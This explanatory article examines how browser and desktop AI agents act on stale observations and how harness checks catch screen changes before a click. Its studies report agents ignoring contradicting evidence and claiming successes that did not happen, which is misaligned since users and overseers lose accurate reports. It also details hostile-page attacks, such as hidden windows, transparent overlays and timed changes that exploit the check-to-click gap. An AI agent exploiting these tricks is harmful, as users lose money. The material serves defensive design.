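Most agents would probably do best with both sources and a harness that compares the values that matter, such as an amount or a recipient. If the values differ, the harness should capture both sources again. It shouldn't assume that the screenshot is right, because in this study the screenshot of a changing page was always the newer capture. If a harness takes the screenshot first, the screenshot may be the outdated one, so the harness should record the time of each capture.

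Agents have difficulty recovering from mistakes made at this stage. In short browser tasks, the researchers introduced a conflict only at the first step and gave the agent accurate observations afterwards. In tasks that normally took two or more steps, agents that followed the wrong structure at the first step failed 97% to 100% of the time. Each episode allowed at most six clicks, so an agent allowed more clicks might recover more often.

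### How many failures involve a missed change

Such experiments create or select the conflict, so they can't show how much it contributes to ordinary failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this. They ran agents on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks of increasing length. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model sorted the failures into seven categories.

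One category, "Environment", includes undetected changes. In the paper's example, a shell command fails for lack of permission, and the agent keeps issuing commands that depend on the failed command. This category accounted for 11.3% of failures on web tasks, 17.3% on operating-system tasks, and roughly one in seven across all four kinds of task.

The share caused by undetected changes alone could be lower, because "Environment" also covers disturbances such as an unstable network, which an agent may notice but be unable to overcome, and the paper doesn't count the two separately. The share could also be higher, because some missed changes probably ended up in other categories. The paper's example of "History Error Accumulation" is an agent that treats a silently failed command as successful.

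The labels are also uncertain. Two experts labelled the same 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one expert was 0.84, also on 40 failures. With seven categories, those 40 may have included only a few environment failures. The share of failures in this category also varied by model, reaching 32.5% for a Claude model. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both are much older than the models available in late 2026.

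Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for ignored evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 60 of those runs. In 41 of these 60, the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and went on anyway. The agents often kept the false belief even when they made a new plan.

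A Claude model did this labelling. Its labels were compared with human labels on where each error began, but not on whether the agents ignored evidence. The sample also leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have noticed and corrected many errors, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. It does suggest that a builder who wants fewer failures should first make sure the agent uses the observations it already gets.

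### Stating the expected effect before acting

One way to do this is to make each action a test. Before acting, the agent records an observable change that it expects the action to cause. Afterward, the harness or a separate model compares the expected change with the actual one. If they don't match, the harness stops every later step that depends on the change.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained phone-operating agents to do the first two parts. The agent predicts the effect of each action, then checks at the next step whether it happened. In training, it gained 1 point for a correct judgment, lost 0.5 for missing a real success, and lost 2 for reporting a success that hadn't happened. When the researchers simulated failed actions, the two trained models chose a correct recovery step in 51.1% and 52.5% of cases, more often than the other open models they tested.

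Their training also assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. A click that cancels the wrong order changes the screen, so an agent that checks only for a change would count it as a success. The expected effect has to name the object and its new state, such as "order 4418 is marked Cancelled".

The comparison should use evidence as close to the real effect as possible. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness that captures the window 0.8 seconds after each successful click or keystroke, so that the model can judge the effect. To check a saved document, the agent can read the file back from disk, because the screen shows only the program's rendering of it.

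Some effects take longer than 0.8 seconds. *EchoPath* (2026) therefore has its checking model choose between "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" and "blocked". If the result is pending, the agent should normally wait and look again, because repeating the action could send a second payment. The harness also needs a time limit, after which it treats a pending effect as a mismatch.

Checking every step with a large model would be slow. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) proposes using a small model that predicts a compressed representation of the next screen and compares it with the real one in 17 milliseconds. Only the steps it flags need to go to the large model. Ordinary code is better still when it can test the action's effect, because an expectation of success can't bias the result.

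An action can have the effect the agent expected and still be wrong. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a checker for phone agents, therefore checks both whether the action had its intended local effect and whether it was a valid step toward the user's goal. If the shopping agent cancels the order for the lamp meant for the shopper's sister, the page will show "Cancelled" as expected, and the check will come too late to prevent the cancellation. Checking effects helps prevent a wrong irreversible action mainly when that action depends on an earlier step that may have failed.

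### A failed folder creation followed by forty moves

Suppose an agent on a Windows computer has to move 40 invoices into a new folder, `D:\archive`. Gemini CLI lost Gupta's files during a similar task.

Before running the command that creates the folder, the agent records the expected effect: `D:\archive` exists and is a folder. The harness notes that all 40 moves depend on this. The command then fails because the agent isn't allowed to create folders on that drive. Whatever message comes back, the harness runs a separate read-only test:

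`Test-Path D:\archive -PathType Container`

This PowerShell command returns "True" only if the path leads to a folder or similar container. Here it returns "False", so the harness holds all 40 moves. The agent can still read the error, list the drive's contents or ask the user for another location, because none of these steps needs the new folder.

The harness has to enforce the stop itself, because an agent with belief inertia might still start moving files if the harness only added "False" to the prompt. The harness should also apply the test to any revised plan that still uses `D:\archive`. If it can't tell which steps depend on the failed one, a simple, cautious rule is to allow only read-only actions until the mismatch is resolved.

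The test should check specifically for a folder at `D:\archive`. If one move got through, Windows could rename the first invoice to `archive`. A test that only checked whether anything existed at that path would then return "True", and the harness would release the other 39 moves.

If the folder does exist, the agent should move one invoice and state that it expects the invoice to be in the new folder, with its name and size unchanged, and gone from the original location. The harness should release the remaining moves only if all of this is true. At the end, the harness should find 40 invoices in the folder.

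None of the studies above measured how much data loss this procedure would prevent. They tested parts of it and mostly measured task completion in simulators or on phone benchmarks. The case for stopping dependent steps rests on the fact that moves can't overwrite anything if they never run.

### Keeping a record of the world in the harness

The harness could instead keep its own record of important facts. After the failed command, the record might read "`D:\archive`: does not exist, tested at 10:42". The model wouldn't have to infer the folder's status from a long history, and code could check the record before allowing a move. This adds little to a direct test for a single folder, but it is more useful in long tasks, where actions depend on many related facts that no single command can verify.

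Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a record for office workflows, called E-Ledger, in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. The agent proposes an action and predicts how it will change the system. Code then checks the proposal against company policy and the recorded facts, and either allows the action, requests more evidence or blocks it. After the action, another model updates the record from the tool's response and saves the supporting evidence.

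The record can become stale because tools don't report everything they change. In the paper's example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee called Alice also changes the equipment's priority, but the tool's response doesn't include the new priority. If the record keeps the old one, the agent's belief is false, and a correctly coded policy check can pass a later transfer that breaks the policy.

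Gao and colleagues address this by also recording hidden rules, such as "assigning equipment changes its priority". When a fact changes without explanation, a model proposes a rule and tests it in a fresh copy of the environment. Of 64 tests, 50 confirmed the proposed rule, 8 confirmed a revised version and 6 were inconclusive. In one case, the model first thought that a $10,000 threshold triggered an automatic cost increase, but tests below the threshold disproved this. The tests took about 13 to 19 interactions on average, and they require a safe copy of the system, which many builders won't have.

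The hidden rules seem to have mattered more than the running record. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the full system completed 75% of tasks without breaking a policy. This fell to 65% without the running record and to 40% without the hidden rules. When the researchers stored proposed rules without testing them, the share of runs that complied with policy fell from 95% to 85%. With only 20 test tasks, each 10-point difference is two tasks and could easily be chance. The drop to 40% is seven tasks and is less likely to be chance. Before it had learned any hidden rules, E-Ledger safely completed 30% of tasks with this model, compared with 35% for a plain agent.

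Like stored memories, rules can go out of date. *EvoBelief* (2026) links each rule to its evidence and to the conditions under which it applies. If a later observation contradicts a rule, the system revises, narrows or retires it.

A harness can also corrupt its own record by entering an action's expected result before checking what happened. If it marked `D:\archive` as existing as soon as the agent issued the command to create it, the code would approve all 40 moves based on a false entry. *StructAgent* (2026), a harness for desktop agents, reduces a related risk by not letting the model that judges each step update the record of overall progress, so misreading one screenshot can't directly cause part of the task to be marked as finished.

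The harness should update its record only from observations and save the time and source of each entry. It also needs an "unknown" value so that it doesn't have to guess whether the folder exists when the folder test times out. It can record "unknown" and keep the moves on hold. An accurate entry can still go out of date, because another person or program can delete the folder at 10:43. Before an irreversible action, the harness should use the record to decide what to test, and then test the folder again.

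## How often the screen changes before the agent acts

A harness's record of a folder can go out of date within a minute, and a screenshot within seconds. Desktop and browser agents usually need several seconds to choose an action, while the software they operate keeps running. If something relevant changes during that time, the agent acts on a stale belief even if it read the screenshot correctly.

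### Several seconds between looking and acting

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between observation and action by running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. The harness logged when it captured each screenshot and when it sent the resulting click or keystroke. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. With only ten tasks, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. Xu also cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones, and Jiang and colleagues estimated 10 to 15 seconds for one browser agent.

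Nearly all of the time between a screenshot and the agent's next action goes to running models. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. One of them, GTA1, takes a screenshot, has a model propose several actions, has a model choose one, and uses a smaller model to find the coordinates to click. These model calls all happen between the screenshot and the action, and they took about 99% of GTA1's total time. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 1%, so speeding up either would barely shorten the delay.

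Late steps in a task could take three times as long as the first ones, because each prompt included the history of all earlier steps. The gap between observing the screen and acting is therefore likely to be longest near the end of a task, which is often when an agent presses Submit or Pay.

Agents have become much faster since then. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort finished an average OSWorld task in about 90 seconds, whereas the 2025 agents could take tens of minutes. But individual steps still take seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 8 to 9 seconds per step. Typically 2 to 3 seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, which leaves about six for the model. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed the time per step but cut the number of steps from 56 to about 32, so each task had fewer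 gaps between a screenshot and the next action.

Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested whether agents miss short-lived prompts because of the time a model spends generating its response. Each prompt called for one of three keys and vanished after 650 milliseconds. An agent that generated its response after seeing the prompt succeeded in 21 of 42 trials. When the same model prepared a response to each possible prompt beforehand and only had to choose one, it succeeded in 33. Predicting ahead didn't help an agent that still had to generate a full response after the prompt appeared. Preparing responses works only when the possible prompts are known in advance. Neither version ever pressed a wrong key, and a late action of this kind usually just wastes a step.

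An action can also arrive in time and still be wrong. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked an agent to click a balloon that drifted across the screen. At 8 pixels per second, the clicks met the deadline but always missed the balloon, because the agent aimed at its position in the first screenshot. When the harness took the position from the latest screenshot instead, with every other timing unchanged, every click hit. The length of the delay alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The agent may never have seen the relevant change, it may have had a newer screenshot and not used it, or the screen may have changed after the agent committed to the action.

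When an agent starts again from a newer screenshot, the screen can change again before it acts. With the balloon moving at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit in all 100 trials, but when the harness made the model choose again, the new click missed in all 100.

For changes that have nothing to do with the agent, the earlier formula for stored facts also gives a rough idea of the risk over a few seconds. If changes happen at an average rate λ and don't reverse, it reduces to

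1 − e^(−λΔ).

A price that changes once a minute on average has about a 10% chance of changing during a gap of 6.51 seconds. A delivery address that changes once a day has about a 1 in 13,000 chance. The formula doesn't cover changes the agent causes, such as a page still loading after the agent's last click.

### What agents do when the page changes

Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when the screen changes before the agent acts. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. They ran ten open-source agents on all fourteen.

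| Kind of change | Constructed cases | Real websites | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on to another advertisement; a late-loading advertisement pushes an item down | Carousels on eBay and Amazon | 35 of 50 |
| Values | A ticket price rises; a rising share price drops; an item sells out; an auction passes the bidding limit | A share price on Yahoo Finance; the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap; a Google Sheets cell that other people are editing | 70 of 70 |
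| Expiry | A one-time password runs out; a CAPTCHA times out | None | 20 of 20 |

Every agent failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five cases in which the layout changed, and the other seven agents failed all five.

The three agents that passed act on named page elements, so if a link moves down the page, the click still lands on it. If the link is gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. How an agent acts mattered more here than how it observes. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

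Naming the right button doesn't guarantee that the amount is still the one the agent read, as with the lamp's refund. It also doesn't help when something expires. In the one-time password case, the agent can type the correct code into the correct field, and the server will still reject it because it has expired.

These results can't show how often such changes happen, because the researchers made the constructed pages change while the agent was planning. They also scored only whether a mismatch occurred, not how much harm it did, and the harm varies a lot between cases. Reporting a Bitcoin price that is a few seconds old counts as a failure, though a person reading the price aloud would have a similar delay. An expired password leads to a rejected login, which becomes a problem if the agent keeps retrying too slowly. Buying something at the wrong price costs the user money immediately.

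### A ticket that rises from $500 to $700

In the ticket case, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the harness takes the screenshot, so the agent correctly decides to buy. While it is planning, the price rises to $700. The agent clicks Buy and pays $100 more than the user allowed. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the change there either.

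Suppose the ticket price rises from $500 to $700 four seconds after the screenshot. If the agent acts 3.18 seconds after the screenshot, the shortest gap Xu measured, it pays $500. If it acts after 6.51 seconds, the average gap, it pays $700. Its reasoning is the same both times, so a reader couldn't tell from the reasoning which purchase broke the instruction.

To prevent this, the harness has to read the price again and compare it with the user's limit, not just with the earlier price. If the ticket had risen from $500 to $580, the binding would also have changed, because the click would accept a different price. But the purchase would still have followed the user's instruction, so stopping it would have been a false alarm.

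### What a stale rate of 17% means

Su and colleagues measured how often screens change when no one has deliberately timed the changes to disrupt the agent. They ran unmodified agents three times on each of 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The share of executed steps that counted as stale was 17.4% with the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 17.2% with Qwen3.8-27B.

A step counts as stale if the screen changes significantly between the screenshot and the action (Appendix E), so the one-in-six figure doesn't mean that one action in six was harmful. The researchers couldn't tell from logs whether an action was still valid on the screen it reached, so they counted visible changes instead. They recorded the screen ten times a second and ignored the clock in the top bar and very small changes, such as a blinking text cursor. Any other change counted if it covered at least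 0.04% of the frame. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is a square about 29 pixels wide, roughly the size of a small icon. A loading symbol in a far corner therefore counts the same as a button that has moved.

More than half of the stale steps began with a screenshot taken too early. Su and colleagues call a step premature if the screen was changing in the half second before the screenshot and changed again before the action, so every premature step is also stale. Premature steps made up 9.6% of all steps with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 11.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. In many of them, the program was probably still responding to the agent's previous action.

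It is hard to choose a fixed wait that avoids this. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the screen settled within 1.22 seconds after half of the actions, but took more than 15.8 seconds after 1% of them. Waits in the official OSWorld agent scripts range from 0 to 10 seconds. Waiting too little can also confuse the agent. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between action and screenshot to 2–28 milliseconds, one agent opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot without it. The dialog appeared in the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between. An agent that receives such a screenshot may believe its click failed and repeat it.

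A stricter measure in the same study counts only actions where at least 5% of the area around the target had changed before the agent acted. This happened in 1.2% of targeted actions with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 1.1% with Qwen3.8-27B. These figures are closer to the risk of a misdirected click, but they aren't rates of harm either. The measure could include a button that only changes colour, but it would miss a change to a ticket price displayed well away from the Buy button, or a change in the shop's database that never reaches the screen.

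NightWatch, the researchers' own system, can cancel an action if its target seems to have changed. On OSWorld-Verified it cancelled about one action every 33 tasks (0.03 per task). With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, those runs averaged roughly 29 steps, and 8.3% of the steps still counted as stale, so about two stale steps per task went ahead. Most of those steps were probably harmless, since the agent completed 68.0% of tasks with NightWatch and 66.3% without it. The cancellation rate depends on NightWatch's judgment, so it may not include every dangerous action. NightWatch also interrupted the agent's reasoning about once every two tasks, for instance when a dialog appeared, which may have prevented some dangerous actions before they needed cancelling.

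Rates are much higher on screens that change constantly. On 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, which include live dashboards, carousels and games, NightWatch cancelled 0.76 actions per task, about 25 times as many as on OSWorld-Verified. With these cancellations switched off, the target had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions. Builders should measure the rate on the software their agent will use, and count changes to the values that matter as well as changes in pixels.

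They also need to separate ordinary changes from deliberate ones. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues found that an advertisement could load late and cover the place where an agent meant to click. The site doesn't time such changes to catch an agent, so a measured average is a reasonable guide to how often they will cause trouble. A hostile page or program can time a change to fall between the agent's last look at the screen and its action, and averages from ordinary screens are of little use for estimating that risk.

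### When the agent read the value several steps ago

The gap starts at the latest screenshot, but an agent may depend on something it read much earlier on a different page. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the location changed after the agent had read it. In the other, the agent approved an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changed before approval. The application didn't announce either change, but the agent could go back to the original page and check.

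In the insurance task, the correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

Suppose the claim is $1,000, the deductible is $100, and the limit falls from $800 to $600 after the agent reads it. The agent should approve $600. If it uses the old limit, it approves $800, and its arithmetic still looks correct.

Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 clinic bookings correctly when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. A reminder to check, with a link to the original page, raised this to 2 of 16. When the confirmation page also displayed the current location, the agent completed 15 of 16 correctly. The agent could use the current location when it was displayed, but rarely looked it up.

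The insurance results depended more on the model. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without help and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 of 10, a difference that could be chance. Opus 5 may have checked again only in the insurance task because the instructions there referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. The clinic instructions contained nothing similar.

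Kadu and colleagues changed the value in all of these runs, so the failures don't show how often such changes occur in real offices. They do show that checking only the current screen can miss an outdated value. A harness that compared the confirmation page before and after the model's last call could have found it unchanged, because the outdated location came from a page the agent had already left.

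## Checking the screen again at the moment of action

A harness can shorten the gap between observation and action by checking the screen again just before the action runs. The agent still takes several seconds to decide, but the latest check can be a fraction of a second old when the click lands. Deciding which changes should stop the click is the hard part, because screens often change for reasons unrelated to the task, and a check that stops for every change can leave the agent unable to act.

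### Recording every change while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues built a validator for browser agents that logs how a page changes while the model is planning. It uses two monitoring functions built into browsers. One detects changes to the page's structure, such as new or deleted elements, edited text, a different link address or a newly disabled button. The other detects when a visible element changes size. The validator tries to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

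It works in four steps:

1. The harness captures an observation and starts both monitors.
2. The monitors log changes while the model plans an action.
3. The harness reads the log just before the action is due to run.
4. If the log is empty, the action runs. Otherwise the harness cancels it and alerts the user that the page has changed.

The validator lets the action run only if it has logged no structural changes and no size changes. When the plane ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 during planning, the validator logs the edited text and cancels the purchase. It would also cancel if the price fell to $450 or an advertisement elsewhere on the page refreshed, because it doesn't assess what a change means.

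Jiang and colleagues added the validator to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 of their test cases, and ran each case ten times. A case counted as a failure if the agent acted on a changed target or value in any run. With the validator, the agent failed none of them. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

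This is good evidence that the validator detects these changes, but not that an agent can work well with it. The test counted a cancelled action as a success, so a validator that cancelled everything would also have scored perfectly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed advertisements, can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts. On a page with a countdown, the text changes every second, so an agent that plans for ten seconds might never be able to press a button.

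### Comparing two screenshots just before the click

Page monitors can't detect a window from another program that covers the browser. For desktop agents, Xu designed Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), which takes a second screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. PUSV runs three tests and cancels the click as soon as one fails:

- **Click area:** a square of 160 × 160 pixels around the click point must score at least 0.92 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.
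- **Rest of the screen:** no more than 0.2% of the other pixels may have changed noticeably. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is an area equal to a square 64 pixels wide.
- **Window list:** no new window may have a title containing a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning".

Xu tested PUSV against a hostile program running on the same desktop. The program changed the screen one second after the agent took its screenshot. In 135 trials, it displayed a corner banner, a warning dialog or a full-screen overlay. In another 45, it raised a hidden window over the "Place Order" button on a checkout page. One version of that window read "Confirm Transfer $9,999". PUSV cancelled the click in all 180 trials.

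Not all of these changes would have redirected a click. Without PUSV, the raised window received the agent's click in all 45 trials, and the full-screen overlay received it in 30 of 45. The banner and the dialog never received it. Only the click-area test detected the raised window, and only the test of the rest of the screen detected the banner. Checking the window list detected nothing that the screenshot tests missed.

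PUSV also cancelled nothing in 30 trials without an attack. With so few trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The test desktop was also mostly still, with ordinary activity changing less than 0.05% of the pixels per second. In one of a separate set of 45 trials, an ordinary browser animation changed 0.4% of the screen and triggered the check. Xu notes that this could have happened without an attack, so it was effectively a false alarm.

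Xu measured an overhead of less than 0.1 seconds per action. When Su and colleagues rebuilt PUSV for their own experiments, it took 1.4 seconds per checked click. Most of the work is capturing a screenshot and listing windows. How long that takes depends on the setup, so builders should measure it on their own systems.

### Using a small model to judge which changes matter

Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, is meant to separate relevant screen changes from harmless ones. Alongside the main model, it uses a much smaller one with 0.8 billion parameters. The harness captures the screen ten times a second and runs the small model when enough pixels have changed, before an action, and while waiting for the screen to settle. For each of a fixed set of questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared, the small model outputs a probability for each answer. Ordinary code then applies fixed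 thresholds to choose between three interventions.

| Intervention | When it can happen | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the main model is reasoning | At least a 50% chance of a new dialog, an error or a different page | Cancels the reasoning and starts the step again from the current screen |
| Void | Just before the action | At least an 80% chance that the target is missing, covered or meaningfully changed, or that a new dialog has appeared | Discards the action and starts the step again |
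| Wake | After the action | No significant change for 0.3 seconds, at least a 99% chance that the screen has settled, and less than a 50% chance that it is loading | Takes the next screenshot |

NightWatch doesn't interrupt for a change that is at least 60% likely to be irrelevant, such as an advertisement or a ticking clock. If the small model never detects that the screen has settled, simpler timing rules end the wait after at most ten seconds.

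In one test, an agent playing a colour-matching game decided to click a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The small model gave a 97% probability that the target was no longer there, so NightWatch voided the click, which would have hit an orange square. The agent's next click was correct.

Ending waits at the right moment also gives the agent better screenshots. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the larger of the two models tested, the share of steps that began with a premature screenshot fell from 9.6% to 2.6% on OSWorld-Verified, and the time spent outside the main model's calls fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task.

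Su and colleagues tested what each intervention contributed by removing them one at a time on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, with the same 5% threshold for a changed target.

| Version | Tasks completed | Targeted actions whose target had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NightWatch | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| Without void | 36.1% | 15.9% |
| Without interrupt | 30.6% | 4.2% |
| Without wake | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Voiding actions accounted for most of the reduction in mismatched clicks. Interrupting had little effect on mismatches, but removing it lowered task completion the most. Interrupts let the agent abandon outdated reasoning early, whereas an action is voided only after the model has finished.

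NightWatch allows at most two voids per step, so a page that keeps changing can't stall the agent. The third attempt can go ahead even if its target has changed again. That may be acceptable in a game, but the harness should stop instead if the action is irreversible.

NightWatch also can't help when the screen changes faster than the main model can respond. The agent failed 21 of the 49 tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. On those tasks, the model took an average of 9.1 seconds per step, and the notification or game state it needed had often disappeared by then.

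### False alarms on pages that keep changing

Su and colleagues compared both systems with an unprotected agent, running each task three times.

| Method | OSWorld-Verified, larger model | DynaCU-Bench, larger model | DynaCU-Bench, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 66.3% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| PUSV | 67.3% | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% | 44.2% | 34.7% |

On ordinary desktop tasks, neither system changed the completion rate much. On changing web pages, the larger model did worse with PUSV and better with NightWatch. The drop with PUSV came mostly from live dashboards, where completion fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, and short-lived notifications, where it fell from 36.7% to 20.0%. A dashboard refresh can change more than 0.2% of the screen without affecting the button the agent is about to click. PUSV cancels the click anyway, and the page may refresh again while the agent is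 choosing its next action.

These differences are uncertain. The fall from 39.5% to 33.3% is a difference of nine runs out of 147. When Su and colleagues ran an unprotected agent with the same two-second wait in NightWatch's control software, it also scored 33.3%, so two nearly identical agents without a check differed by as much as the agents with and without PUSV. The smaller model gained nothing from NightWatch. The evidence of wasted work is more direct. On the desktop tasks, PUSV discarded an average of 15.0 seconds of the larger model's output per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for NightWatch.

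Loosening PUSV's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the number of changed pixels doesn't reliably show whether a change matters. Changing the ticket price from $500 to $700 in ordinary-sized text alters only one digit, far fewer pixels than the threshold of about 4,100. If the price is outside the square around the Buy button, PUSV would probably allow the purchase, but a rotating advertisement on the same page could make PUSV stop it.

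Checking only the target avoids false alarms from changes elsewhere on the page. The code for browser agents in Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, checks the target as part of each click. When an agent clicks by coordinates, Chromium compares the element now at that point with the one in the last observation. When the agent names an element, Chromium checks that nothing covers it. Chromium also refuses to click a disabled form control.

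The browser refuses to click a changed or covered target only if a software setting is on. When the setting is off, the browser logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. The click can also go ahead if there is no usable earlier observation to compare. A builder should therefore test that the protection is active. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists similar checks, none of which compares the price. Before a click, exactly one element must match the agent's description, and it must be visible, still, uncovered and enabled.

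A short summary of the whole page has a similar weakness. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a browser agent that records the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and selected element before and after each action. If none of these change, the harness sends the agent a message that its action had no detectable effect. Ticking clocks and rotating carousels don't change the summary, which makes it useful for detecting whether an action had an effect. But as a check before a purchase, it would miss a price rise from "$500" to "$700", because the text stays the same length. Han found the same problem with pop-up labels and added a comparison of the text itself for those cases.

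### Changes that leave the screen looking the same

In Xu's third kind of attack, a transparent layer covered a checkout page after the agent took its screenshot. The "Place Order" button looked the same, but clicking it sent the form to the attacker's address. PUSV let the click through in 44 of 45 trials, and the browser animation mentioned above caused the only cancellation. NightWatch would probably miss this change too, because its small model also works from screenshots.

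*The Verifiable Action Card (2026)* explains that a button's label is weak evidence of what the button does, because whoever controls the page also controls the label. The real effect depends on where the form sends its data, what its fields contain and where any link leads, so a faithful check has to read those directly.

Monitoring the page's structure can expose some invisible changes, but Jiang and colleagues' validator can miss other changes. The attributes they list include a link's address but not a form's destination. Their monitors cover embedded frames from the same website but not from other sites, and payment forms often come from another company's site. The browser function they use also doesn't report when a script replaces the contents of a text box, such as a recipient's name. Their tests included none of these cases.

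A check can also fail because it relies on an old snapshot. In a small browser test, *Nexus* (2026) changed the selected item after the agent had decided what to do. When the harness took no new snapshot after the change, the action affected the wrong item in both attempts. The harness therefore has to read the live page, since even the latest snapshot may be out of date.

Even a live reading covers only what the page contains, so it could have missed the changed location in the clinic bookings.

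### The gap between the check and the click

The browser runs the check and the click as separate commands, so the page can change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. Their monitors also report changes with a slight delay, so a change made just before the check may not be in the log yet.

A hostile page would have to guess when the gap will occur. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified model, the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds. If the gap lasts *w* seconds and is shorter than that range, the best chance of hitting it with one change is

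*w* / (*b* − *a*).

With a gap of 0.13 seconds and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In real tests, a page that always changed at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one that changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. The formula predicts about ten times as many successes, perhaps because real planning times vary more than it assumes.

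A low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring if the page gets many attempts. At 0.3% each, 100 independent attempts would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. Many of the failed attempts would trigger the validator, so a harness should treat repeated cancellations on one page as a reason to leave that page.

The benefit of a late check is easier to estimate for ordinary changes. A price that changes once a minute on average has about a 10% chance of changing during a 6.51-second gap, but only about a 0.2% chance during a 0.13-second gap. Slower checks leave longer gaps, so the chance rises to roughly 0.4% with NightWatch's small model, which takes about 0.25 seconds to answer before an action. If a check takes 1.4 seconds to finish after capturing the screen, the chance is about 2.3%. Xu estimates that a second call to a large model would take about five seconds, nearly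 as long as the original gap.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze the relevant part of a page, or carry out a click only if a condition sent with it still holds. Either could close the gap inside the browser. But a price or stock level can still change in the shop's database before the order arrives, so only a condition that the server enforces can close the gap completely.

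### A procedure for a purchase button

These results suggest a check that compares only the values on the page that matter. No study has tested the procedure below as a whole. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular desk lamp and send it to the user's sister, for no more than $45 including delivery.

At the start, the harness records these conditions from the user's request. It shouldn't take them from the model's later notes, which may already contain a mistake. When the agent proposes to click Buy, the harness first waits for earlier changes to the basket to take effect. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a system that restricts what browser agents can do, shows that a rule allowing purchases under $50 can otherwise approve the wrong amount if the quantity has changed but the displayed total hasn't. Amazon disables its checkout button until the total updates, but an agent can't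 rely on every shop to do the same.

Ordinary code then reads the item, price, recipient and button from the live page in one pass.

| What to read | Act if | Re-plan if | Stop and ask if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and quantity | The order contains one of the requested lamp | The quantity is wrong and the agent can correct it | The lamp is sold out or the shop has substituted another |
| Total price | The final total is $45 or less | The total is still updating | The final total is above $45 |
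| Recipient | The name and address are the sister's | The form has switched to another saved address | The sister's address is missing or has changed |
| Target | The same button is visible, uncovered and enabled, and submits to the shop's expected checkout address | The button has moved, or something covers or disables it | The button submits to an unexpected address |

The harness allows the click only if all four checks pass. A new advertisement blocks the click only if it covers the button. If any failed check requires stopping, the harness stops. After any other failure, the agent re-plans from a fresh observation, and the harness repeats every check before the next attempt.

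The harness also has to handle values it can't read. Some websites use special fonts that make the digits on the screen differ from the characters in the page's structure. On one site Han examined, this affected only 3.5% of a line, but the agent needed that part. Han's tool replaces such characters with question marks. A harness should treat the result as unknown and get the value from a fresh screenshot, or stop if it still isn't clear. If many parts of the page run scripts when clicked, the form may not show where the order will go. The harness should also stop the purchase if the destination is unknown.

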